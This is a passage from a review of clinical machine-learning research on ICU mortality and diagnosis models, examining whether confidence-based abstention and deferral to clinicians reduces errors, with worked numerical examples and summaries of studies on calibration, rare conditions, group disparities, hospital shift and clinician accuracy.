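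The first-day prediction also becomes less informative the longer a patient stays. *Timing of onset of persistent critical illness in Japan* grouped ICU patients by their predicted risk at admission. In the group with a predicted risk below 33%, 3.9% died in hospital, compared with 39.8% of those still in the ICU on day 28. In the group above 66%, mortality was 81.9% on day 1 and 62.6% among those still there on day 7. A patient who was mildly ill at admission but is still in intensive care four weeks later is no longer at low risk. A new prediction would take that into account, but deferring the patient on the first day would help only if the doctor could foresee the long stay.

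Some of the missing information may be in how the patient's condition develops. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis (2026)* describes a network trained on pairs of sepsis patients who started equally ill but had opposite outcomes. The network learns to give the patient with the better outcome a lower severity score over 24 hours.

### Rare values and rare diagnoses

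Real test data contain few patients with the most dangerous vital signs, so a model can score well without handling them properly. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues built artificial patients to test how models handle such cases. They made almost all of their 177,507 test cases by taking the 48-hour records of five MIMIC-III survivors with healthy values and moving one or more vital signs into a dangerous range, leaving everything else unchanged. For another 12, they simulated patients getting worse by changing three other healthy records step by step in the direction that most increased the model's error.

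The table shows how often three models trained on MIMIC-III rated these patients as high-risk. An LSTM is a neural network that processes a series of measurements in order, and the channel-wise version first processes each type of measurement separately.

| Test cases | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vital sign in a dangerous range | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
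| Several vital signs in a dangerous range | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Patients getting worse | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Both neural networks failed to respond to very slow breathing, high body temperature, low blood oxygen and abnormal blood sugar. For body temperatures below 34 °C, the channel-wise network predicted a risk of 1% to 8%, well below the 22% needed for an alert. It predicted a risk near zero in 15 cases of severely impaired consciousness. Logistic regression handled impaired consciousness better, but it detected at most one end of the dangerous range for each vital sign, because its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as an input increases. When six vital signs were dangerously high at once, it predicted a lower risk than for the healthy patient used as the starting point. A transformer, a newer type of network, responded to more of the dangerous values but still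 missed slow breathing and high temperature. Adding synthetic deaths to the training data hardly helped.

Pias and colleagues report that the models failed to recognize 66% of the "injuries" in these tests. The figure counts artificial test cases, so a hospital cannot use it to estimate what share of its own patients a model would miss. Virginia Tech's press release, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025), misread it as 66% of critical injuries in hospitals going unnoticed. Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025) reports the same result as an average of 34% recognized and explains that the researchers had altered the patient data.

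The labels are also open to dispute. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the cases, and the researchers labeled the rest from published normal ranges. They assumed a patient died if the vital signs stayed in a dangerous range. A real patient with high blood sugar and otherwise normal values might well survive, so a predicted risk below 22% is not always a mistake. Real patients also rarely breathe far too slowly for two days while every other measurement stays normal. But a model is hard to defend if its predicted risk falls as six vital signs become dangerous, or if it gives a deeply unconscious patient a risk near zero.

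Rare diagnoses cause a different problem. Peysakhovich, Caruana and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Diagnosis Uncertain Models for Medical Risk Prediction*, studied models that predict death before staff have established a diagnosis. Such a model averages over the possible diagnoses:

risk = Σ P(diagnosis | measurements) × P(death | measurements, diagnosis)

Suppose 95% of patients with the same measurements have an ordinary infection with a 10% risk of death, and 5% have a resistant one with a 60% risk. The model predicts a 12.5% risk of death for all of them, which is correct for the group but far too low for those with the resistant infection. In one MIMIC-IV example, the average risk was 45%, but it would have been 29% if *E. coli* had caused the patient's sepsis and 69% if *Staphylococcus aureus* had.

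The 30,938 patients in the data had 2,807 different main diagnoses, an average of 11 patients per diagnosis. For the common diagnoses tested, models that had never been trained on a diagnosis still ranked its patients by risk at least as well as models trained only on that diagnosis. But the predicted risks for a diagnosis were often consistently too high or too low. For bleeding in the brain, for example, they were too low. The proposed system shows the average risk, a pessimistic risk and the diagnoses that account for the pessimistic one, so a doctor can see which test would resolve the uncertainty.

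### Severity and difficulty

The eICU results support using extreme physiology or a high severity score to identify likely false alarms, but not missed deaths. If a hospital deferred every patient who was on a ventilator at the time of their worst breathing rate, it would defer about 27% of its patients, by Stenwig and colleagues' counts. These would include about 60% of the consistent false alarms, but only 90 of the 546 consistently missed deaths. They would also include 69% of the deaths the algorithms had consistently predicted correctly.

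Outcomes for very ill patients can be among the easier ones to predict. In the Japanese registry, predicting death for everyone with an admission risk above 66% would have been right about 82% of the time. Errors are more common just above the threshold, where patients are only moderately ill.

An extreme value can also make a model confident for no good reason. If the log odds of death in a logistic regression are −2 + 0.5x, an input of x = 2 gives a risk of 27%. If a recording error turns the 2 into 20, the risk becomes 99.97%. With a weight of −0.5, the same error lowers the risk from 5% to almost zero. Neural networks can behave similarly. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) multiplied single inputs to ICU mortality models by 10 to 10,000, and most of the models were more certain about the corrupted records than about the originals. Multiplying by 10,000 imitates a data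 error rather than an illness, but models can also be confidently wrong about values within the observed range, as the artificial patients with dangerous vital signs show.

A simple check for impossible or dangerous values could catch some of these cases, whatever the model's confidence. Pias and colleagues suggest applying medical rules first, so that patients with obvious danger signs never reach the model, but they did not test this. They expect writing such rules for changing measurements to take much manual work, and they expect an overly strict filter for unusual patients to send too many to staff. Feng and Dubin propose distance from the threshold as an extra check for ICU doctors. They tested how well it predicts errors, but not whether doctors who receive the flagged patients judge them any better. None of these studies tested deferring patients to real clinicians based on severity,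 rare values or missing data.

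## Whether confidence scores pick out the errors

Suppose 1,000 patients enter an ICU and 100 of them die. A model abstains on the 200 patients it is least confident about and predicts survival for the other 800, of whom 20 die. Its accuracy on the patients it keeps is 97.5%, but it predicts none of those 20 deaths. A model that kept 700 survivors and all 100 patients who died, and predicted 80 of the deaths with no false alarms, would have the same accuracy.

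To see what abstaining changed, assume that the first model would otherwise have predicted death for 100 patients and been right about half of them:

| | Predicted to die, died | Predicted to die, lived | Predicted to live, died | Predicted to live, lived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 patients | 50 | 50 | 50 | 850 |
| 200 deferred | 50 | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| 800 kept | 0 | 0 | 20 | 780 |

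Deferring the 200 least confident predictions removes 80 of the 100 errors, and accuracy rises from 90% to 97.5% on the patients the model keeps. But all 50 correct predictions of death are also deferred, so the doctors lose those warnings and get 200 patients to review. Nobody is prompted to look at the 20 kept patients who will die.

### Twenty-five conditions and five models

Lechuga López and colleagues tested confidence scores on ICU patients whose MIMIC-IV records they could pair with chest X-rays. The models predicted which of 25 conditions, such as kidney failure, stroke or shock, each patient had. One model used only the vital signs and laboratory values, another only the X-ray, and three (MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra) combined the two. The researchers ranked the predictions by entropy and abstained on a growing share of patients. Selective AUROC is the AUROC among the kept patients,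 averaged over all levels of coverage.

They also measured the expected calibration error, which as a formula is

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model is 90% confident about 800 patients and correct for 85% of them, and 60% confident about another 200 and correct for 70% of them. The calibration error is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percentage points. The class-specific form does the same calculation using only the patients who have the condition, or only those who do not.

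| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | Calibration error, all patients | Patients with the condition | Patients without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.4% | 60.4% | 14.3% |
| X-ray only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.4% | 54.7% | 5.7% |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1% | 49.2% | 8.9% |
| DrFuse | 0.726 | 0.677 | 2.5% | 52.0% | 9.7% |
| MeTra | 0.707 | 0.661 | 2.3% | 55.5% | 11.6% |

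On average over the 25 conditions, abstaining made every model worse at ranking the patients who remained, but the effect varied widely by condition. With abstention, MedFuse's AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.872 for respiratory failure, but for stroke it fell from 0.856 to 0.560, little better than guessing. The effect depended mostly on how common the condition was. MedFuse improved on all nine conditions present in more than 23% of the training patients, but on only one of the 16 rarer ones.

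In all three combined models, conditions with a high calibration error among the patients who had them also tended to have poor selective AUROC. Lechuga López and colleagues conclude that the models often assign low confidence to correct predictions and high confidence to incorrect ones, especially for rarer conditions, and that the low overall error hides this.

However, their class-specific figure can be high even when a model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a 10% probability of having it. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it is 90% confident that each patient is free of the condition. It is wrong about every patient who has it, so its class-specific error for those patients is 90%. MedFuse's results for gastrointestinal bleeding, which 7% of the training patients had, are similar. Its error was 89.6% among patients with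 bleeding and 7.2% among the others, while a model that gave everyone a 7% probability would have errors of 93% and 7%. For rare conditions, a high figure may therefore mean only that the model barely separates patients who have the condition from those who don't.

### Why abstaining can lower AUROC

Even a model whose risks are all correct can lose AUROC by abstaining. The invented unit from the start of this reference has 700 patients with a 2% risk of death, 200 with a 15% risk and 100 with a 60% risk:

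| Patients the model keeps | Coverage | Error rate | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 8.4% | 0.86 |
| All but the 60% group | 90% | 4.9% | 0.74 |
| Only the 2% group | 70% | 2.0% | 0.50 |
| All but the 15% group | 80% | 6.8% | 0.88 |

A model that uses entropy abstains on the 60% group first and the 15% group next. The error rate falls each time, but so does AUROC, because the model has set aside the patients who were easiest to rank as high-risk. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) explains that the usual theory of abstention scores each prediction separately, whereas AUROC compares pairs of patients. The paper therefore proposes choosing the abstentions that raise AUROC.

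This probably explains part of the drop that Lechuga López and colleagues measured, since the drop was concentrated in rarer conditions and the overall calibration errors were small. The drop would still matter to a hospital that wants to use the kept predictions to find sick patients.

The researchers tried to repair the models with loss upweighting, which makes errors on patients with a rare condition count more during training. In MedFuse, this cut the calibration error among patients with the condition from 49% to 8% and raised selective AUROC from 0.705 to 0.764. For stroke, selective AUROC rose from 0.560 to 0.872. But the overall calibration error rose from 2.1% to 4.9%, and the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, worsened from 0.135 to 0.197. DrFuse and MeTra improved less, and the researchers say the improvements depended on the condition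 and were rarely statistically significant.

The invented unit suggests why upweighting can improve abstention while distorting the predicted probabilities. If each death counts 8.6 times in training, which balances deaths against survivors, the three predicted risks become about 15%, 60% and 93%. The middle group is now closest to 50%, so the model abstains on it first and AUROC rises to 0.88, as in the last row of the table. But the model now displays a 15% risk for a patient whose risk of death is 2%. A hospital could get the same benefit by keeping the original risks and deferring patients in a lower risk band, as Chow's rule does when a missed death is weighted more heavily than a false alarm.

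Temperature scaling left selective AUROC at 0.705. This standard correction makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule, so with two outcomes it does not change which patients the model is least confident about.

All these results come from one collection of ICU data, and the test patients came from the same hospital as the training patients. The models identified medical conditions rather than predicting death. Lechuga López and colleagues say their experiments do not establish what causes the miscalibration.

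### Confidence scores in mortality models

MedFuse usually lost AUROC by abstaining when about one patient in ten had the outcome, which is roughly the share of ICU patients who die in hospital. A related system, MedCertAIn, did better when the outcome was death. In *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026) trained this network by penalizing confident predictions on bad inputs. To create some of these inputs, they cut off the start of patients' records, added noise or reversed the order of the measurements, and blurred or inverted the X-rays. They also included patients whose records and X-rays seemed to match poorly.

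MedCertAIn predicted death in hospital about as well as other models and had substantially better selective AUROC than the alternatives tested, so confidence scores for mortality can be improved. But selective AUROC averages over every level of coverage. A hospital would still need to know how many deaths occur among the patients the model doesn't defer to clinicians at the coverage level the hospital plans to use.

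Two models with similar coverage can also make predictions for very different patients. In 2022, researchers compared two designs for predicting ICU deaths in MIMIC-IV. One was a single classifier that abstained when its confidence was below a threshold. The other, a boosted design, put a second model in front of the classifier to predict whether the classifier would be right, and only patients who passed this check got a prediction. The researchers expected the boosted design to balance errors and abstentions better. Instead, they found that the single classifier was more likely to keep patients who died, while the boosted design rejected them as difficult.

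A likely reason is that mortality models are wrong about a larger share of deaths than of survivors. A model that learns to predict errors then learns, in part, to predict death, as Feng and Dubin's did. Rejecting these patients is useful if a doctor reviews them promptly, but if the unit relies on the model for alarms, many of the patients who most need one will not get it. Overall accuracy and coverage do not show whether rejected patients are reviewed or missed.

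*Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) reports abstention rates separately for patients who died and patients who survived, using 54,473 MIMIC-IV stays. It sets the decision threshold at 10.6%, the death rate, or at 20%, rather than at 50%.

In some tests, uncertainty scores were higher for the cases the model got wrong. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning for trustworthy prediction of long-term outcome after endovascular thrombectomy* describes a model for stroke patients whose clots doctors had removed through a catheter. Its average uncertainty was 0.32 for patients it classified correctly and 0.57 for those it misclassified. When the model abstained on the 64 most uncertain patients, its AUROC on the rest was 0.92, but it made no errors only among the 43 patients it was most certain about.

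Valeriano (2025) reports better results on health data when the hardest cases are removed from the training set and the model abstains when its confidence is low. The model still gives predictions for most patients. In a mortality model, the hardest training cases would include the unexpected deaths, and removing them might make the model more confident about patients whose deaths it fails to predict.

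### When abstaining steadily improves accuracy

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives an exact condition for accuracy to rise, or at least never fall, as a model abstains more. For any two confidence levels a < b, the condition is

accuracy(confidence between a and b) ≤ accuracy(confidence of b or more)

Raising the confidence threshold lowers accuracy on the remaining cases if the model is more accurate on the cases removed than on those kept. Suppose a model is right about 92% of the 300 patients it scores with moderate confidence and 88% of the 500 it scores with high confidence. Abstaining on the 300 lowers accuracy from 89.5% to 88%. Doku calls such a range of confidence scores an inversion zone. An ICU model could have one if it gave many patients with dangerous vital signs a risk near zero.

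Inversions are less likely, according to Doku, when the uncertainty comes from missing data than when it comes from a change in the world. The main evidence is a set of film ratings. Confidence was the number of past ratings, and the error is the root mean squared error in stars:

| Share of predictions withheld | Error for new users | Error for later ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 |
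| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 |

Withholding more predictions kept reducing the error for users who were not in the training data. For ratings from a later period, it reduced the error at first but then increased it, because a long history of ratings is little evidence of whether someone's taste has since changed. Resetting the confidence thresholds on recent data didn't help. With 15% of predictions withheld, the average error was 1.032 after resetting and 1.028 without it. Using disagreement between five versions of the model to choose which predictions to withhold worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001 when a quarter were withheld.

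In Doku's clinical test, a model assigned each of 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV to one of 12 care pathways. Accuracy kept rising as coverage fell, from 35% at full coverage to 64% at 23% coverage and 93% at 3%. This is good evidence that the confidence score is useful, though very few patients remain at the higher accuracies. The test did not include predicting death or applying the model to a later period, and Doku acknowledges that the evidence of failure comes mainly from one set of film ratings.

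Doku recommends checking, before using a model, that its accuracy on past cases rises from each confidence band to the next. The model in the opening example would pass, with 60% accuracy on the deferred patients and 97.5% on the kept ones. It would fail if the check included only patients who died, because it was right about 50 of the 80 it deferred and none of the 20 it kept. Most mortality models will have some inversion like this, since anyone who dies despite a very low predicted risk is a confident error. A hospital can at least count these patients before deciding how much to rely on the score.

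Combining confidence with other scores does not necessarily change which patients are deferred. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* tested a "trust gate" that combines confidence with two other scores on MIMIC and eICU patients. In all six tests, the gate made the same decisions as deferring the least confident predictions. The other two scores were averages for the whole model, so they could move the cut-off but not change how patients were ranked.

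### Gaps between groups of patients

A confidence score can work for most patients and fail for a minority. Suppose a model is right about 92% of 900 patients in group A and 80% of 100 patients in group B, and abstains on a fifth of each group:

| | Errors before | Errors among the deferred | Errors among the kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy on the kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A (900 patients) | 72 | 54 of 180 | 18 of 720 | 92% | 97.5% |
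| Group B (100 patients) | 20 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 80% | 80% |

Overall accuracy rises from 90.8% to 95.8%, but the accuracy gap between the groups grows from 12 to 17.5 percentage points. In group A, the model's errors have low confidence, so abstention removes most of them. In group B, the model's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. Group B makes up a tenth of the kept patients but accounts for almost half of the remaining errors.

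Jones and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that abstention can widen gaps in accuracy between groups even as it improves the average, so a developer who looks only at the average will think abstention is working. How a group fares depends on how its correct and incorrect predictions are spread over the confidence scale. Abstention worked well on models that were already equally accurate for all groups.

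*Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey of later research, describes accuracy without abstention as a strong indicator of how large the gaps will become. It points to the remedy Jones and colleagues used, group distributionally robust optimization. This method trains a model to reduce its error on the group where its error is currently highest, instead of its average error.

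Even before abstention is introduced, ICU models often perform better for some patient groups than for others. SOFA-2, for instance, ranks patients aged 18 to 44 by risk much better than those aged 75 and over. This difference is a reason to measure error rates on the kept patients by age before introducing abstention. It does not prove that abstention would make matters worse for older patients, since Jones and colleagues did not test ICU scores. Abstention rates also need checking, because a group could have few errors among its kept patients only because the model rarely makes predictions for that group.

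### New hospitals and later patients

The performance of ICU mortality models varies significantly between hospitals, as *A Common Longitudinal Intensive Care Unit data Format (CLIF)* notes. Confidence thresholds have the same problem. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal prediction of death on 106,488 records from 82 eICU hospitals and 58,879 patients from six care units in MIMIC-IV. The study set thresholds at some hospitals or units and tested them at others, where conformal prediction's guarantee no longer applies.

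The prediction sets were meant to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. You et al. split patients into two groups by whether staff had recorded a particular measurement, choosing one whose availability varied widely between sites. The table shows how far coverage in the worse-served group was from 90%, on average, in percentage points. The columns differ in whether all patients share a cut-off or each group has its own.

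| Data and model | One cut-off for all | By recorded measurement | By predicted risk (three groups) | By outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eICU, logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| eICU, decision trees | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| eICU, neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| MIMIC-IV, logistic regression | 8.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| MIMIC-IV, decision trees | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
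| MIMIC-IV, neural network | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

Using separate cut-offs for patients with and without the measurement reduced the gap in every row. But when You and colleagues evaluated each eICU hospital separately, the improvement shrank for all three models, and for the decision trees the separate cut-offs widened the gap. Errors in opposite directions had cancelled out when the hospitals were pooled. For example, if 84% of the sets at one hospital contain the true outcome and 96% do at another of the same size, the pooled figure matches the 90% target exactly, although neither hospital's figure does. Pooling may also explain why the gaps look smaller in eICU than in MIMIC-IV, where each test covered a single care unit.

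Time can have a similar effect. *Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data* tested several mortality models on 4,878 patients from a separate period, 19.8% of whom died in the ICU. All the models did worse than in the original test. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, kept its ranking ability best, with an AUROC of 0.78, but was poorly calibrated.

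Poor calibration alone can make a rule based on confidence fail. Suppose a model abstains when the predicted risk is between 20% and 80%, and at a new hospital its predictions are half of what they should be. A patient with a true risk of 30% gets a predicted risk of 15%, so the model confidently predicts survival instead of abstaining. This error does not show up in the AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

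A hospital may also struggle to predict how well a model will perform on its own patients. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) examined predictions of abnormal laboratory results at three eICU hospitals whose patients differed from those in the training data. Staff had tested only some patients, and the hospitals differed in how they chose whom to test. Estimates of performance could be misleading if they corrected for only the change in patients or only the selective testing. Hospitals record whether each patient died during the stay, so mortality models largely avoid the problem of selective testing.

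### How defenders of abstention respond

Supporters of abstention can accept most of these findings and still blame how developers set the thresholds. One remedy is to calibrate separately for patients who died and patients who survived. This kept the sepsis model CPMORS close to its target error rate among patients who died, even at other hospitals.

But calibrating by outcome did not help the groups that You and colleagues examined, and the gap grew from 6 points to 9 for the decision trees in MIMIC-IV. Each kind of calibration helps the groups it was designed for, so a hospital that cares about deaths, age groups and patients with missing tests has to check all three.

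Another remedy is to recalibrate the model with local data. *Real-time machine learning model to predict short-term mortality in critically ill patients* describes a model from a single academic hospital that performed well on MIMIC-III, eICU and a database from Amsterdam. Its developers still advise caution and say that other hospitals may need to recalibrate it. In the example where predicted risks are half of what they should be, doubling them would correct them. A unit with 10% mortality needs about 500 patients to observe 50 deaths, so even a simple correction can take time.

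Recalibration of this kind moves the band of deferred patients up or down the risk scale. If the model gives two patients the same risk but overlooks a dangerous condition in one of them, recalibration cannot separate them. The later film ratings had roughly the same problem, because new thresholds could not add information that the confidence score lacked.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field, distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. In ambiguity rejection, the model declines to predict because the patient's two possible outcomes are hard to tell apart. In novelty rejection, it declines because the training data contained few or no similar patients. A threshold on the predicted risk can do only ambiguity rejection, so novelty rejection may need a separate detector.

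Feng and colleagues' outlier detector did not improve the remaining predictions for older patients, although the case for a separate detector is sound in principle. A detector that finds unusual patients is useful for abstention only if the model is also wrong about them more often. A hospital can check this on past patients with known outcomes.

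## Whether clinicians do better on the deferred patients

In most studies of ICU prognosis, doctors and nurses predict death for all kinds of patients, including the many easy ones a model would handle itself. These studies do not single out the patients a model would defer.

### How well ICU staff predict death

In *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006), Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues reviewed 12 studies that compared doctors with severity scores in the first 24 hours after admission. The doctors were better at telling who would die, with an AUROC of 0.85 in seven of the studies combined, compared with 0.63 for the scores. Sinuff and colleagues still considered both only moderately accurate and saw limited use for first-day predictions in clinical decisions.

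The scores in those studies did poorly by current standards, since SOFA-2 reaches an AUROC of 0.79. In some later comparisons, doctors have no clear advantage. *Predicting hospital mortality* (Patrício, Marques and colleagues, 2012) reports an AUROC of 0.84 for SAPS II, 0.77 for consultants and 0.67 for residents. Only 18 of the 72 patients died, so the differences could be due to chance. *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on MIMIC-IV records and ECGs. It predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.86. Four clinicians assessed a sample of the same cases. One predicted death better than the model, one about as well and two worse.

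Clinicians' accuracy in predicting death varies widely between hospitals. Cox, Onrust and colleagues (2021), in *The simple observational critical care studies*, asked a doctor, a nurse and a student to predict independently, within three hours of admission to a Dutch ICU, whether each patient would leave the hospital alive. The AUROC was 0.68 for doctors, 0.62 for nurses, 0.61 for students and 0.70 for the three predictions combined. Ramos, Dias and Forte (2018), in *Physicians' ability to predict hospital mortality in acutely deteriorating patients*, found an AUROC of 0.61 for doctors' predictions in 2,374 referrals to intensive care in Brazil. But Bogaert, Depauw and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of ICU nurses versus physicians and impact of ICU experience*, found AUROCs of 0.90 for doctors and 0.85 for nurses when they predicted death in the ICU for 162 surgical patients in Ghent.

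Some of this spread may come from how the researchers put the question. Cox and colleagues asked for a yes or no, while Bogaert and colleagues asked about the probability of survival. When a doctor answers only yes or no, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. In the invented unit from the start of this reference, the model has an AUROC of 0.86 with its three levels of risk. If its output were reduced to "dies" for risks above 50% and "survives" for the rest, its sensitivity would be 58%, its specificity 96% and its AUROC 0.77, even though the underlying risk estimates would be the same.

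### Sicker patients and uncertain staff

High overall accuracy can hide poor results on difficult patients. In *Accuracy of physician and nurse predictions for 28-day prognosis in ICU* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), doctors at a Shanghai hospital correctly predicted 90% of the time whether a patient would be alive after 28 days. Since 15% of the patients died, predicting survival for everyone would have been right about 85% of the time. For patients with an APACHE II score of 15 or more, the doctors' accuracy fell to 78%. These patients accounted for 39% of the doctors' predictions but 87% of their errors. Ramos and colleagues also found that doctors were more likely to misjudge sicker patients. Many of the models' false alarms are for severely ill patients too, so the patients who are hard for models and for doctors probably overlap.

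Experience made no significant difference among the Shanghai doctors. Nurses with more than ten years in the ICU were right 93% of the time, compared with 53% for those with less than five years. However, only 15 of the unit's 60 nurses took part.

Doctors can sometimes tell which of their predictions to trust. In 2013 and 2014, doctors and nurses in five Philadelphia ICUs predicted the outcomes of 303 patients who had needed a ventilator or drugs to support their circulation. The doctors felt confident in their predictions of death within six months for about 40% of patients. Their AUROC was 0.90 for those patients and 0.70 for the rest. For death in hospital, confidence made little difference (0.68 and 0.64). Overall, the doctors foresaw 29 of 69 deaths in hospital and predicted about 20 others that did not happen.

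Clinicians' predictions of death also tend to be more accurate when colleagues agree. PulmCCM's *ICU Prognosis is Easy, Except When It's Not* summarizes a study in which William Meadow and colleagues at the University of Chicago asked up to four staff members each day whether each of 560 ICU patients would survive to discharge. Of the patients for whom everyone predicted death on at least one day, about 84% died. When staff disagreed, predictions of death were right only 52% to 66% of the time. Senior doctors tended to be more optimistic and nurses more pessimistic, but neither group was clearly more accurate when they disagreed.

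The uncertain cases were mostly patients who stayed longer. Only a fifth of the patients were still in the unit after three days. About half of this group eventually died, and staff disagreed about three quarters of the group. A model that defers long-stay patients because their risk is close to 50% would often pass them to staff who disagree with each other about them.

### Three clinicians and an AI agent on the same 72 patients

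A more direct test is to examine clinicians' predictions for patients a model is known to have misjudged. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, an AI agent that chooses which records to read and then gives a probability for each outcome. Eight hours after patients arrived in the emergency department, it predicted whether they would die within 90 days. Three ICU clinicians, one of them a resident, also predicted 90-day mortality for 72 of the patients from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. They did not know the agent's answers or the outcomes.

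Bao and colleagues deliberately included many of the agent's errors, so the agent was wrong about 33 of the 72 patients (46%), compared with 26% in the full data. At least two of the three clinicians were also wrong about 20 of those 33 patients, and all three were wrong about 10. A majority vote of the clinicians would therefore have corrected 13 of the 33 errors.

The clinicians' reported sensitivity and specificity imply 80 errors in their 216 predictions. Together with the counts of shared errors, this limits how often they can have been wrong in each group:

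| | Agent wrong (33 patients) | Agent right (39 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions by the clinicians | 99 | 117 |
| Wrong predictions | 50 to 63 | 17 to 30 |
| Error rate | 51% to 64% | 15% to 26% |

The clinicians were thus roughly two to four times as likely to be wrong when the agent was wrong than when it was right. Deferring all 72 patients to one of these clinicians would still, on average, have reduced the errors from 33 to about 27. A hospital could not count on this gain, because the researchers used the known outcomes to find the agent's errors. When they weighted the cases to match the full data, the agent's AUROC was 0.84 and the clinicians' ranged from 0.82 to 0.89. That comparison is imprecise because the weighting reduced the effective sample size to about 15 cases.

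Asking clinicians whether they are sure might not settle who should decide. Three clinicians were unsure about 76%, 51% and 21% of the 90-day predictions, and the one who was unsure least often had the lowest AUROC.

The three clinicians had all the records offered to the agent, a median of 124 per patient, and took a median of 3.4 minutes to predict each outcome. When all three and the agent were wrong, another doctor reading the same record would probably not have helped. But the study cannot show how well the doctors treating these patients would have predicted their outcomes, because those doctors could also examine the patient, speak to the family and watch the response to treatment. We can also infer little about ICU doctors in general from three people who had each worked exclusively in intensive care for 1.5 to 2.5 years.

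In a separate test, Bao and colleagues had the agent diagnose 546 emergency admissions. A confidence threshold flagged 277 of them for review, including 67 of the 71 that the agent got wrong. The agent was correct on about 76% of the flagged cases. In an earlier study, four physicians correctly diagnosed 78% of 290 similar admissions, but those included easy cases. If physicians do even slightly worse than that on the flagged cases, their review would not reduce the number of errors, even though the threshold flagged nearly all of the agent's errors.

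### Dividing chest X-rays between a model and physicians

The clearest case for deferral comes from diagnosis rather than prognosis. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) studied acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung failure that doctors diagnose partly from chest X-rays. Nine physicians and a model assessed 414 X-rays from 115 patients in Michigan, though not every physician read all of them. The study treated the majority view of the other physicians as the correct answer.

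| X-rays | Share of all | Physicians' accuracy | Model's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difficult (at least two physicians disagreed with the majority) | 25% | 70.2% | 67.8% |
| Not difficult | 75% | 84.4% | 89.9% |
| Model uncertain | 20.8% | 69.8% | 59.6% |
| Physician uncertain | 5.6% | 62.6% | 79.4% |

Physicians found the deferred X-rays harder than average too, but the model's accuracy fell much further. Both were uncertain about only 1.7% of the images. Farzaneh and colleagues then compared several ways of combining the two:

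| Who decides | Accuracy | X-rays a physician reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician alone | 80.8% | all |
| Model alone | 84.7% | none |
| Physician, or the model if the physician is uncertain | 82.4% | all |
| Model, or a physician if the model is uncertain | 86.9% | about 21% |
| Average of both ratings | 86.0% | all |
| Weighted average, usually 70% model | 87.1% | all |
| Physician, with a second physician if the model disagrees | 87.1% | all, and 23% twice |

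Letting the model defer was nearly as accurate as the best alternatives and took far less of the physicians' time. Physicians were about ten percentage points more accurate than the model on the fifth of X-rays it deferred, so deferring added two points to overall accuracy, as the team-error formula predicts. This gain is small enough that the confidence intervals overlap. Starting with the physician helped less because physicians seldom said they were uncertain.

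However, the researchers only simulated the collaboration by combining answers they had already collected. The physicians never saw the model's output or knew which images it would defer. They could also consult other clinical information, while the model had only the image. Judging answers against other physicians' opinions may also favor the physicians, because a mistake that most of them share counts as correct. That cannot happen in mortality prediction, where the outcome does not depend on physicians' opinions.

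### What clinicians know that the model does not

The best evidence that ICU staff know something useful that a model's inputs leave out comes from the Philadelphia ICUs. Adding doctors' and nurses' predictions to a statistical model of the patients' clinical data significantly improved its predictions of death, both in hospital and within six months.

Some of this knowledge probably comes from examining the patient. A doctor can see mottled skin or feel cold hands and feet, and the record may not include either. Cox and colleagues add that staff can take account of unlikely events and of information that algorithms do not have. Doctors follow the course of the illness, so they may know that a patient with poor blood results looked worse an hour earlier. They may also know that the patient does not want to go back on a ventilator.

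A model's inputs partly reflect what doctors think, because staff order tests such as lactate when they suspect a problem. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, argue that hospitals may therefore overestimate how well a model works on patients whose problems staff have not yet noticed. They cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models using only administrative data and records of staff activity, without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, performed almost as well as published models that used the full record.

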